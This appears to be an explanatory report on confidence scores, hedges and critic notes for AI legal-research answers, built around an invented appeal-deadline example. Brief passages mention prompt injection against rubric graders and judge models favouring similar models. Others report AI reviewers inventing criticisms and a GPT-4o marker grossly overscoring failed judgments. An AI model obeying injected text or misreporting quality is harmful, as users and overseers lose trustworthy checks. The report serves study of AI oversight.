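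Vaquill explains more of its method. Its software first reduces the model's raw confidence, because Vaquill assumes that models overstate their certainty. The software then raises the number if two checks agree, and raises it more if three or more do. Vaquill doesn't publish its multipliers, but if they were 0.8 and 1.2, a raw 95% would drop to 76% and then rise to about 91%. Vaquill cites a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence of overconfidence, while John and colleagues cite it as evidence that models are well calibrated on standard tests.

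All of the checks rely on the same retrieved passages, although Vaquill describes them as independent. If the search missed the 60-day rule, they could all support an answer of 30 days. The displayed score is also an average that leaves out claims the system couldn't check against any source. Vaquill excludes these claims because they had lowered the scores of careful, analytical answers. An answer can therefore have a high score even if no source supports its main conclusion.

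Vaquill suggests that buyers ask a product something its sources can't answer and see whether its confidence drops. A law firm could learn more by asking the product 100 past questions with known answers and counting how many it got right at each confidence level.

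## How readers respond to confidence scores

Few readers have time to check every answer, and a confidence score should help them choose which ones to check. In the earlier example of 100 answers in three confidence groups, 26 answers are wrong. A reader with time to check 40 answers would find about 10 errors by picking at random and 14 by checking those with the lowest scores.

But scores can also lead people to check less. Someone who checks only the ten answers marked 40% would find five errors but miss any in the rest. This approach misses more errors when a system gives its wrong answers high scores. In John and colleagues' test on Indian contract law, a reader who checked only the answers scored below 9 out of 10 would have found none of Meta AI's errors.

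A good test of a confidence score would record what readers check and which errors they catch. Many studies record how much readers trust the answer, which is easier to measure.

### What people think a percentage means

For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly, and ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Four of the six researchers did the work at Meta, which makes one of the chatbots in the survey.

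All the interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was. One said it would help them decide "how much research I should put in myself". But they disagreed about what a percentage meant, and several switched between meanings during a single interview. The table takes the meanings reported by Warren and colleagues and applies them to an invented case, in which a score of 85% appears beside an incorrect 30-day appeal deadline.

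| What the reader thinks 85% means | What the reader might conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | The deadline could be wrong and is worth checking |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Most of the answer is right, but the deadline might not be |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | The cited rule is the right one to read |
| The sources mostly agree | Nobody disputes the deadline |
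| The system has already checked the answer | There is no need to check it again |

The last belief is the most dangerous. One interviewee took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and so saw no need to repeat the work. If a wrong answer had a high score, this reader would skip the check that might have caught the error.

In the survey, 77% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about legal matters, and 79% said the same about health. But few of them asked for a confidence rating, which was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. Looking for more information online was among the most common.

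### Trust before and after the truth comes out

In the experiment, each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

Warren and colleagues compared six displays:

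- no indicator
- a "high" or "low" confidence label
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated it again. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

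| Comparison | Before learning the truth | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: label over percentage | 0.13 | No significant effect of display |
| Trust: source icons over percentage | 0.16 | No significant effect of display |
| Trust: right answer over wrong answer | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Overall impression: source icons over bubble | 0.20 | No significant effect of display |
| Overall impression: right answer over wrong answer | 0.12 | 2.40 |

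The displays made little difference at first and no detectable difference once people knew the truth. Initial trust was lowest with percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred them because they seemed exact.

People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, right answers averaged 3.77 on a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, and wrong ones 3.62. Answers marked as high confidence also averaged 3.77, and those marked low 3.62. The indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned it without regard to whether the answer was right. A wrong answer marked "high" would have seemed about as accurate as a right answer marked "low".

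Trust fell by 1.4 points on average when users learned that an answer was wrong and rose by half a point when they learned it was right. The drop was larger if the chatbot had expressed confidence, so Warren and colleagues suggest that systems should err towards low scores. That may protect a product's reputation, but it wouldn't in itself help users catch errors.

The experiment measured participants' impressions and did not test whether they caught errors. Participants had no decision to make and no working links to open, and none of the questions was about law. The results are good evidence that these displays barely change first impressions, but they don't show whether a lawyer who sees a confidence score of 30% would look up the rule.

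### Disclaimers, highlights and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 2025) measured how people responded to right and wrong advice. They recruited 400 Americans online and asked each to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in two photographs of jars. The LSAT questions require careful reading but no legal knowledge. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers.

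One group saw plain advice. The others saw one of three changes:

- **Disclaimer.** Every piece of advice ended with the same reminder to verify the information.
- **Uncertainty highlighting.** Words to which the model had given a low probability appeared in red or pink. The cut-offs were about 37% for red and 61% for pink.
- **Withheld answer.** The advice argued for an answer without stating it, so the reader had to work it out. In the bean task, it left out the final calculation.

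The LSAT results below cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last two columns use these rates to estimate how often people would handle conflicting advice correctly, by following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions per 100 if half the advice is right | Correct decisions per 100 if 80% is right |
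|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 55 | 62 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64 | 68 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57 | 54 |
| Withheld answer | 58% | 63% | 61 | 59 |

Highlighting and withholding the answer both helped people reject wrong advice, and those gains are unlikely to be due to chance. People also followed right advice less often with either method, although these drops could be due to chance. If the drops are real, highlighting does more harm than good when more than about 56% of the conflicting advice is right, and withholding the answer does more harm than good above about 70%.

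Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. It was identical on every answer, so it could not have helped anyone identify the wrong ones. It may have prompted people to think again. Bo and colleagues caution that users may learn to ignore a warning that never changes, and their participants saw the disclaimer only four times.

The disclaimer's advantage did not clearly carry over to the bean task, where withholding the final figure reduced the share of people who moved at all towards good advice from 91% to 67%, perhaps because some didn't want to do the sum. There were only two questions of each kind, so the results may also depend on the particular questions.

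#### Confidence after a bad decision

People also rated their confidence in their own answers before and after seeing the advice. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they had handled the advice wrongly than when they had handled it correctly. In separate analyses of each display, the difference was statistically significant only with highlighting. The disclaimer did better in one respect, because people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong.

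Highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, but it did not make them better at judging their own decisions. A lawyer in the same position might reject a correct authority and feel more certain as a result.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A system can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 people in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four. One group saw answers with no hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate which answers were wrong.

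First-person hedges reduced agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People who worked without the AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is less surprising given that the system was wrong half the time.

The overall gain hides a cost in right answers rejected. The table compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group that saw both.

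| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

An impersonal hedge made people reject about 15 more wrong answers in every 100, but also about 12 more right ones. A first-person hedge made them reject about eight more wrong answers and three more right ones. This breakdown was exploratory, so these figures are less certain than the overall result.

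The first-person group also rejected 43.6% of unhedged wrong answers, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing doubt in some answers may have made people warier of the rest. If so, the benefit came partly from general caution, as it probably did with the disclaimer.

People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of unhedged ones. They were also less willing to use the system again than people who saw no hedges, which gives vendors a commercial reason to avoid hedging.

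Small changes in how an answer expresses confidence can greatly affect how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may therefore be partly chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large for chance to explain. Developers who turn a score into words would need to test the words as well as the number.

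#### Hedges beside a source link

A hedge might also lead people to open a link they would otherwise ignore. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in a pilot study with trivia questions. People opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged answers. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was unrelated.

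The pilot had only six participants, and the unrelated sources were easy to recognise. Half of the answers were right whether or not the source matched, so an answer rejected for its unrelated source could still be right. The result suggests a way of combining the two features, but a legal citation that doesn't support the claim is much harder to recognise than a link to the wrong subject.

### Lawyers and law students

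No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have given lawyers or law students the same legal answers with and without a confidence score. Williams found that evidence on reliance is missing for legal AI in general. Bo and colleagues came closest by testing people on LSAT questions, but their participants were ordinary online workers who got only 36% right on their own.

In John and colleagues' survey of law students, 81.6% knew that submitting an invented case to an Indian court could lead to contempt proceedings. Many still checked AI output only some of the time, so knowing the penalty evidently doesn't make everyone check. John and colleagues want to extend their research to practising advocates and judicial officers.

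Lawyers can tolerate more false alarms than most people, because a lawyer who doubts a correct answer can look up the rule and then accept the answer. But many lawyers already distrust AI research tools, so a confidence score might not make them much more cautious. It would mainly help them see what to check.

### One score or several

A long answer can contain a dozen claims, some much less certain than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether finer detail helps. They showed 192 people the same AI answers to eight hard medical questions, four of them answered wrongly. One group saw no score. The others saw one of three displays:

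- a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less certain

Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. Because the questions were yes-or-no, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants rejected can be calculated from how often they agreed with it.

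| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Answers for which people opened a link | Answers for which people searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 83% | 48% | 56% | 34% |
| One score | 77% | 45% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Score for each step | 82% | 48% | 32% | 25% |
| Word shading | 89% | 43% | No significant change | No significant change |

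No display made people more accurate overall. Word shading made participants agree with the AI more, although designers usually add it to make readers more careful. One possible reason is that most words had little or no shading, which could have made the whole answer look reliable. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

People who saw a score for each step opened fewer links and did fewer searches, but agreed with the AI about as often as people who saw no score. Villavicencio and colleagues think these participants may have used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. They searched on 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, while people who saw no score showed no significant difference between the two. Step scores therefore seem to have helped people choose which answers to check but led them to check less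 overall, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

Some people who tried hard to check the answers still made mistakes. One participant reported verifying them carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half right.

The scores differed in how they were computed as well as in their level of detail. The model generated uncertainty estimates for the whole answer and for each step, while the word shading came from token probabilities. The researchers also did not correct the scores for the overconfidence typical of current systems, so better-calibrated scores might have led to better decisions.

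The choice of what to highlight may matter as much as how fine-grained the highlighting is. Warren and colleagues describe a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers worked faster when the display marked code they were likely to have to edit. In legal advice, the equivalent would be marking the claims most likely to need correction, rather than the words to which the model gave the lowest probability.

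#### The appeal deadline, scored both ways

This invented answer is for the person who lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. Of its five claims, only the deadline is wrong. The deadline's confidence score is somewhat below certainty in the first column and close to certainty in the second.

| Claim | Correct? | Score with doubt | Score without doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can appeal to a federal court of appeals | Yes | 98% | 98% |
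| You start by filing a notice of appeal with the district court | Yes | 97% | 97% |
| The court charges a filing fee | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| A late notice usually ends the right to appeal | Yes | 95% | 95% |
| You have 30 days to file | **No** | 45% | 94% |
| **Average for the whole answer** | | **86%** | **96%** |

Suppose an AI answer about an appeal makes five claims, and the confidence score for the filing deadline is only 45%. If the four background claims score high enough, the average is still 86%, and many readers would probably accept the answer. The average hides the low score on the one claim that could make the person lose the appeal. Separate scores would put 45% beside the deadline, and the reader would have one claim to check instead of five.

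A designer could combine the scores differently. Multiplying them gives the chance that every claim is right, if errors in one claim are unrelated to errors in another:

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.45 ≈ 0.39

A score of 39% is a much stronger warning than 86%, but it still doesn't show which claim is weak. Multiplying the claims' probabilities also penalises long answers. An answer with 20 claims, each 97% likely to be right, would score only about 54% (0.97²⁰), and a reader who saw many such scores might start to ignore them. Showing the lowest score, 45%, avoids the penalty for length, but the weak claim still needs to be labelled.

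Separate marks don't help in the second column, because the deadline looks about as safe as everything else. A reader who sees 94% beside it may be less likely to open Rule 4(a)(1)(A) and read the exception, just as step scores reduced checking in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment.

Dividing the answer into smaller claims wouldn't solve this. The answer never mentions the exception for federal agencies, so there is no claim about it to score.

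## Notes that say what an answer leaves out or gets wrong

Source links and confidence scores attach to text, so they can't reveal what an answer omits. Williams reports that a New York judge named "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem with AI-generated filings. It includes ignoring appellate decisions that bind the court. A filing with this flaw could still cite only real cases and describe them accurately.

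An examiner finds omissions by comparing an exam answer with what a good answer would contain, and software that writes examiner-style notes needs a similar standard. It can use a fixed checklist, a rubric written by experts, or a second language model's knowledge of the law. The notes will probably miss anything the standard leaves out.

### What a note contains

The table lists the parts of a useful note, with a sample for the 30-day answer in the case against the Department of Veterans Affairs.

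| Part of the note | Sample |
|---|---|
| Issue missed | The answer doesn't consider whether a federal agency is a party to the case. |
| Exception or contrary authority not mentioned | Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. |
| Fact assumed | The answer treats the Department as a private opponent. |
| Fact the user should supply | The date on which the court entered judgment. This note assumes 1 May 2026. |
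| Seriousness | High. You could give up an appeal that you still have time to file. |
| What to check next | Read Rule 4(a)(1)(B), and check the parties and the date on the judgment. If they are as you described, the deadline is 30 June 2026. |

Assumed facts and missing facts need separate lines because they are fixed in different ways. The system can correct the mistake about the Department from the user's question, but only the user or the court file can supply a missing date. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes a similar distinction when drafting rulings on Polish public contracts. It labels a claim "undecidable" when the case description lacks a necessary fact, so that nobody confuses it with a claim that fails in law.

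One mistake can also cause several others. If the answer also says that an appeal filed in mid-June would be late, that statement is wrong only because the 30 days are wrong. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade written legal answers, explains that German examination law calls this a follow-on error and forbids examiners to penalise it a second time. Software could follow the same rule by writing one note about the federal agency and listing the affected dates under it.

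A false note could do more harm than the error it was meant to catch. Suppose the software shows the 60-day note to someone who sued a private company. That person might wait until day 50 and lose an appeal that the original answer would have saved. The note should therefore state the condition along with the deadline, so the reader can see whether the deadline applies.

### Fixed checklists

A checklist works when every case of a given kind must meet the same requirements. A legal expert writes the list once. For each new case, software extracts the relevant facts, compares them with the list, and reports any requirement that the case doesn't meet or the answer leaves out. The default-judgment assistant that Worledge and colleagues tested works in roughly this way. A checklist for federal civil appeals would require the system to identify the parties every time, even though most appeals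 have the same deadline.

Karp and colleagues built a checklist of formal requirements for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. A language model extracted facts such as when the contract notice appeared, when the appeal arrived and how much the appellant paid. Fixed code then chose the sentences for the written assessment, so the model could not make up its own wording. On 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on seven yes-or-no items and 98.1% on nine others, mostly dates, counts and fees.

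A checker with high average accuracy can still fail on the rare cases that matter most. Only 4% of the appeals in the data were late, so a checker that assumed every appeal was on time would have been right 96% of the time.

Defaults are another weak point. The Polish system assumed that the appellant had met some requirements that the exam's case description left open. This is sensible in an exam, because examiners would normally mention a defect they wanted candidates to find. In legal advice, the same default would treat every opponent as a private party unless the user said otherwise. A note asking the user for the missing fact would be safer.

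A checklist also misses any requirement its author left out, and someone has to update it when the law changes. It works badly for open-ended research questions, where nobody knows in advance which requirements will matter.

### Expert rubrics

A rubric lists the points that a good answer to a question, or type of question, must contain. John and colleagues wrote rubrics for their test on Indian contract law. Under one of them, an answer passes only if it denies recovery of costs and cites the 30 days' written notice that a 2018 amendment requires. It also lists two likely mistakes, applying the older discretionary rules and inventing a notice period. Software could turn those descriptions into notes with little rewriting.

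Nagl proposes a marking procedure that could also produce notes:

1. An expert writes or reviews the rubric before any marking begins, and decides how much each point is worth.
2. A language model checks the answer against each point and quotes the passage that earns credit.
3. Ordinary code confirms that the quotation appears in the answer and adds up the marks, because language models make arithmetic mistakes.
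4. The examiner reads the answer and makes the final decision.

When the model marks a point as missing, it has no passage to quote, so it must give a reason instead. Code can therefore confirm the evidence for giving credit but not the evidence for an omission, which a note depends on.

Nagl also distinguishes four results: not met, not applicable, uncertain, and check failed. In the deadline example, a rubric point about federal agencies would be "not applicable" to a dispute between two companies and should produce no note. If the user hasn't named the opponent, the result is "uncertain" and the software should prompt the user for the name. In these cases, pass-or-fail marking would either report a flaw that doesn't exist or fail to prompt the user.

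Rubrics take experts a long time to write. Nagl reports that each question in PLawBench, a set of Chinese legal practice tasks, took about three hours of expert time to build, including its rubric. Rubrics written by language models have so far been worse than those written by experts. A product open to the public will also receive many questions for which nobody has written a rubric.

Some legal questions have more than one defensible answer, and a rubric built around a single solution may mark a sound argument as an omission. None of the automatic graders that Nagl reviewed had been tested on candidates who took a different but defensible approach. In a related study of Thai bar exam essays, the grading rules left one point open. On that point, 22 of 26 language models used as judges gave scores that matched or came close to the majority view of three examiners, and none reproduced the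 defensible minority view. Notes from such a model would be of little use to a lawyer whose client needs the minority argument.

An answer can also contain hidden instructions that manipulate the software grading it. Nagl cites a study of rubric-based graders in which such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. A legal answer that copies text from a hostile web page could carry such instructions to the software that writes the notes.

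### A second model as critic

A critic model receives the question, the answer and usually the retrieved sources, with a prompt to identify what is wrong or missing. Because it needs no checklist or rubric, it can review answers to any question, but asking a model whether anything is missing works badly.

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges, which are models that check AI-written notes of medical consultations against the transcript. Each of 500 pairs had a sound note and a copy with a single error. A judge that guessed would score the flawed copy lower half the time. Eight versions of the judge scored it lower in 79% to 94% of pairs where the error was added or altered text, but in only 50% to 63% where a fact was missing.

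The AI judges had the full transcript, including the missing facts. Telling a judge to look for omissions, asking it eight times and rewriting the prompt all failed to make it detect omissions well enough to be useful. Fox and colleagues suggest this is because an omission gives the model no text to examine.

The software detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. Fox and colleagues tried this both as separate steps and as a single prompt. The table applies their error rates to 100 notes, assuming that 20 omit something.

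| Method | Omissions found (of 20) | Sound notes wrongly flagged (of 80) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask eight times whether the note is accurate and complete | 8 | 26 | 25% |
| List the facts, then check each one in separate steps | 5 | 2 | 69% |
| List and check the facts in a single prompt | 7 | 5 | 60% |

Listing the facts greatly reduces false alarms, but both methods still miss most omissions. They also failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. The eight basic judges ran without extended reasoning, to match the cost and speed limits of a working product, so a critic with more time to reason might do better. The choice of model also matters, since one of the basic designs found about 20% of omissions and wrongly flagged no more than 4% of sound notes when a Gemini model was the judge.

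A legal critic could use the same method by listing the facts in the user's question and the conditions in each retrieved rule. For the deadline answer, the list of facts would include the Department of Veterans Affairs. Even without information about the 60-day rule, the critic could point out that the answer never uses this fact. The list of conditions would include the cross-reference to Rule 4(a)(1)(B), which the critic could look up.

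Omissions are still harder to find in a legal answer than in a consultation note, because the consultation transcript contains everything the note should cover, while the retrieved legal sources may be incomplete. If an exception appears only in a case that the search missed, the critic can't list it as an omission.

#### Why a second model misses the same points

Two models often learn from similar text. If most of their training text on civil appeals mentions a 30-day deadline, both may miss the rule for federal agencies. A critic that works only from the first model's search results will also share any gap in them.

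*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

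Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake:

Shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

They apply it to false statements that both models accept, but it works equally well for omissions:

- p₁ is the share of important points that the first model misses
- p₂ is the share that the critic misses
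- ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated

In this invented example, the first model misses 20 of 100 important points. Gorbett and colleagues measured the average correlations, which are 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

| Critic | Points the critic misses | Correlation | Points that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
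| Misses unrelated to the first model's | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Same family | 20 | 0.36 | 10 |
| Different family | 20 | 0.26 | 8 |
| Same family, but more accurate | 10 | 0.36 | 6 |

A critic from another model family helps a little here, but a more accurate critic helps more. Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 15 openly available models on true-or-false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal signals and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

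A different kind of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language models repeated nearly all of the marking errors that the decision model Jev made with high confidence. The cause is uncertain, but disagreement among the human markers may explain part of the overlap.

Software can catch some shared errors by testing for contradictions. It could ask each model separately whether "the deadline is 30 days" and "the deadline is longer than 30 days" are true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, which is clear without knowing the law. But a model that accepts the first and rejects the second is consistent and still wrong about the Department. Giving the critic its own search for exceptions would address the cause more directly.

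### How well machines mark legal answers

Studies of automated marking test whether a model can recognise a good legal answer, which it has to do before it can write a useful note. Most compare the model's marks with a person's, although human markers often disagree with each other. Nagl describes a German study in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 practice exams without a points scheme. On a scale of 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average.

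Models agree with human markers more closely when they have guidance written for the specific question. Nagl reports these results for GPT-5:

| Exams | Measure of agreement | Without specific guidance | With specific guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German criminal law | Weighted kappa | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| German public law | Weighted kappa | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Four US law school finals | Correlation | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.93 |

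Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. The guidance was a sample solution and grading scheme in Germany and the professor's rubric in the United States. The German result did not hold for the next model, GPT-5.1, which agreed less with the human markers when given the same guidance. A vendor would therefore need to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

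Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using rubric-based marking for practice feedback and for comparing AI systems, but only as an aid to the examiner when a grade counts. A note on legal advice looks like practice feedback, but the reader may act on it, and the stakes can be higher than in an exam.

#### Swiss law exams

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. For the open questions, three language models score each answer against the professor's own. Only the lowest score counts, which limits the effect of one model scoring too generously. Two legally trained researchers refined the scoring prompt to penalise errors such as invented statutes.

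Three legal experts independently scored 50 of the answers from 0 to 10. Fan and colleagues then compared the automated score and each expert's score with the average of the other two experts' scores. The automated score was closer to that average than the three experts' scores were on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, respectively. The experts' scores differed by 1.95 points on average.

This is good evidence that models can score legal answers when they have a professor's answer to compare with, but a research product has no such answer for a new question. The comparison also covered only the scores, and a model can give a fair score while naming the wrong flaw.

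#### The Polish appeal-chamber exam

Karp and colleagues found much worse results when three AI systems took the written exam for membership of the National Appeal Chamber. Each system wrote a judgment, and the official examining committee marked it. GPT-4o also marked the judgments, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| System that wrote the judgment | Total out of 100: committee | Total: GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, out of 30: committee | Legal provisions: GPT-4o | Language, out of 10: committee | Language: GPT-4o |
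|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

The committee failed all three. GPT-4o gave them high marks, with little difference between the best and the worst. Nearly all the marks it gave beyond the committee's were for legal substance, and the two sets of marks for language were close except for Bielik's. Style may still have had an indirect effect, because GPT-4o's comments dealt mostly with surface features. The judgments also looked legally sound to the committee at first, and it found the faulty reasoning only on a closer reading. Karp and colleagues cite earlier research showing that model judges favour long answers, but did not test the effect of length themselves.

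Three judgments marked by one older model are too little evidence to show how current models would do. GPT-4o was also the most lenient of four models that Fan and colleagues compared. But the exam suggests that giving a marker the correct analysis is not enough. A reader who relied on this marker's notes would have learned almost nothing about statutes that the judgments misapplied or, in some cases, invented.

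### Does criticism help people find flaws?

No known trial has compared how people judge legal answers with and without a critique. The closest is the default-judgment trial, but its AI system gave recommendations on fixed requirements and did not criticise another system's answer. Evidence on critiques comes from software, science and medicine.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they reported some that didn't exist. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the people were useful mainly for rejecting false criticisms. This may not apply to law, because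 a programmer can test a criticism by running the code, while a lawyer has to research it.

#### How many flaws critics find

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, found 71, and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission.

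Pooling critics worked well here because the systems often missed different errors. This is consistent with the research on shared mistakes, since models can differ on many errors and still all miss some others.

Litvak did not measure how many of the reported flaws were false. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and found 71 planted errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real problems in the original papers, but a reader would have to check them all to find out. AI reviewers certainly make some false criticisms. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gives examples of reviewers that received only the text of a paper but still wrote confident, specific criticisms of its figures. An AI reviewing legal advice could similarly criticize an exhibit that nobody had uploaded.

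#### Warnings during real work

In a large study in Kenya, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested whether notes improve finished work. They studied AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinicians' records during a patient visit. It shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The notes are about the clinicians' own decisions, not answers from another AI system.

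The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health. Independent physicians reviewed a selection of the records and found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could be due to chance. Most of the researchers were from Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

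Fewer errors in the final records don't show how many warnings were false, but an audit of an earlier version gives some indication. Penda's quality team judged 85 of 100 responses from that version good or outstanding, 14 neutral and none harmful. The remaining visit was too poorly documented to assess.

Clinicians had to request advice from that earlier version. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. The later version ran automatically, but its warnings had to arrive before the clinician explained the plan to the patient, because changing it afterwards was awkward. Penda also relaxed the standard for red alerts about incomplete patient histories, since too many alerts could lead clinicians to ignore them all. The share of visits that began with a red result fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some errors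 before the tool flagged them.

A legal product could copy the three levels. It would be justified in interrupting the user to warn of a possible loss of the right to appeal, but could show a note about a missing secondary case only when the user clicks an icon. The product's designers would have to set the thresholds by testing with lawyers, because there are no comparable figures for legal notes.

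### Keeping the full source in view

Elena Glassman's research group at Harvard instead avoids leaving text out. The group develops "AI-resilient" interfaces, which help people notice and judge an AI system's choices and recover from the wrong ones.

One of the group's prototypes, GP-TSM, replaces the usual summary. It repeatedly shortens each sentence while keeping it grammatical, then displays the full original text with the less important words in paler type. A reader can skim the dark words and go back to the pale ones when needed. Because all the original wording stays on the page, the software can't invent a rule or leave one out.

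Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, argue that courts need interfaces that show what an AI answer leaves out or gets wrong. They discuss Judge Kevin Newsom, who asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. A chat window shows only one answer, which hides how much the model's answers vary. The paper recommends showing several answers side by side and, for long documents, keeping the whole text visible and highlighting the key passages.

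This could help with the appeal deadline, because the full sentence in Rule 4(a)(1)(A) includes the exception that a short quotation may cut off. But the sentence is still grammatical without the exception, so software that works like GP-TSM might show the exception in the palest type, where the reader could easily skip it.

Keeping the full text also doesn't help readers notice a document that the search never found. Reading it takes time, too, which is manageable for a paragraph of a court rule, but a question that depends on 40 judgments needs a summary.

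The evidence so far covers what lawyers want but not which errors they catch. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, showed GP-TSM and two other prototypes to 22 legal professionals and asked whether and how they would use them. Researchers could test error detection by showing people the 30-day answer with a short quotation, the full rule or a written note, and counting how many notice the exception. The features can also be combined. For example, a note about federal agencies could open the full rule with the exception highlighted.

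### When a high score and a serious note disagree

A system could give the 30-day answer a confidence score of 94% and also attach the serious note about federal agencies. No known experiment has tested how readers respond to such a conflict. Nagl's marking procedure sends certain problems to the examiner regardless of the model's confidence, because confident mistakes most need catching. These problems include contradictions, failed quotation checks and solutions that the rubric doesn't cover.

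Averaging the score and the note into a single number would hide the conflict.

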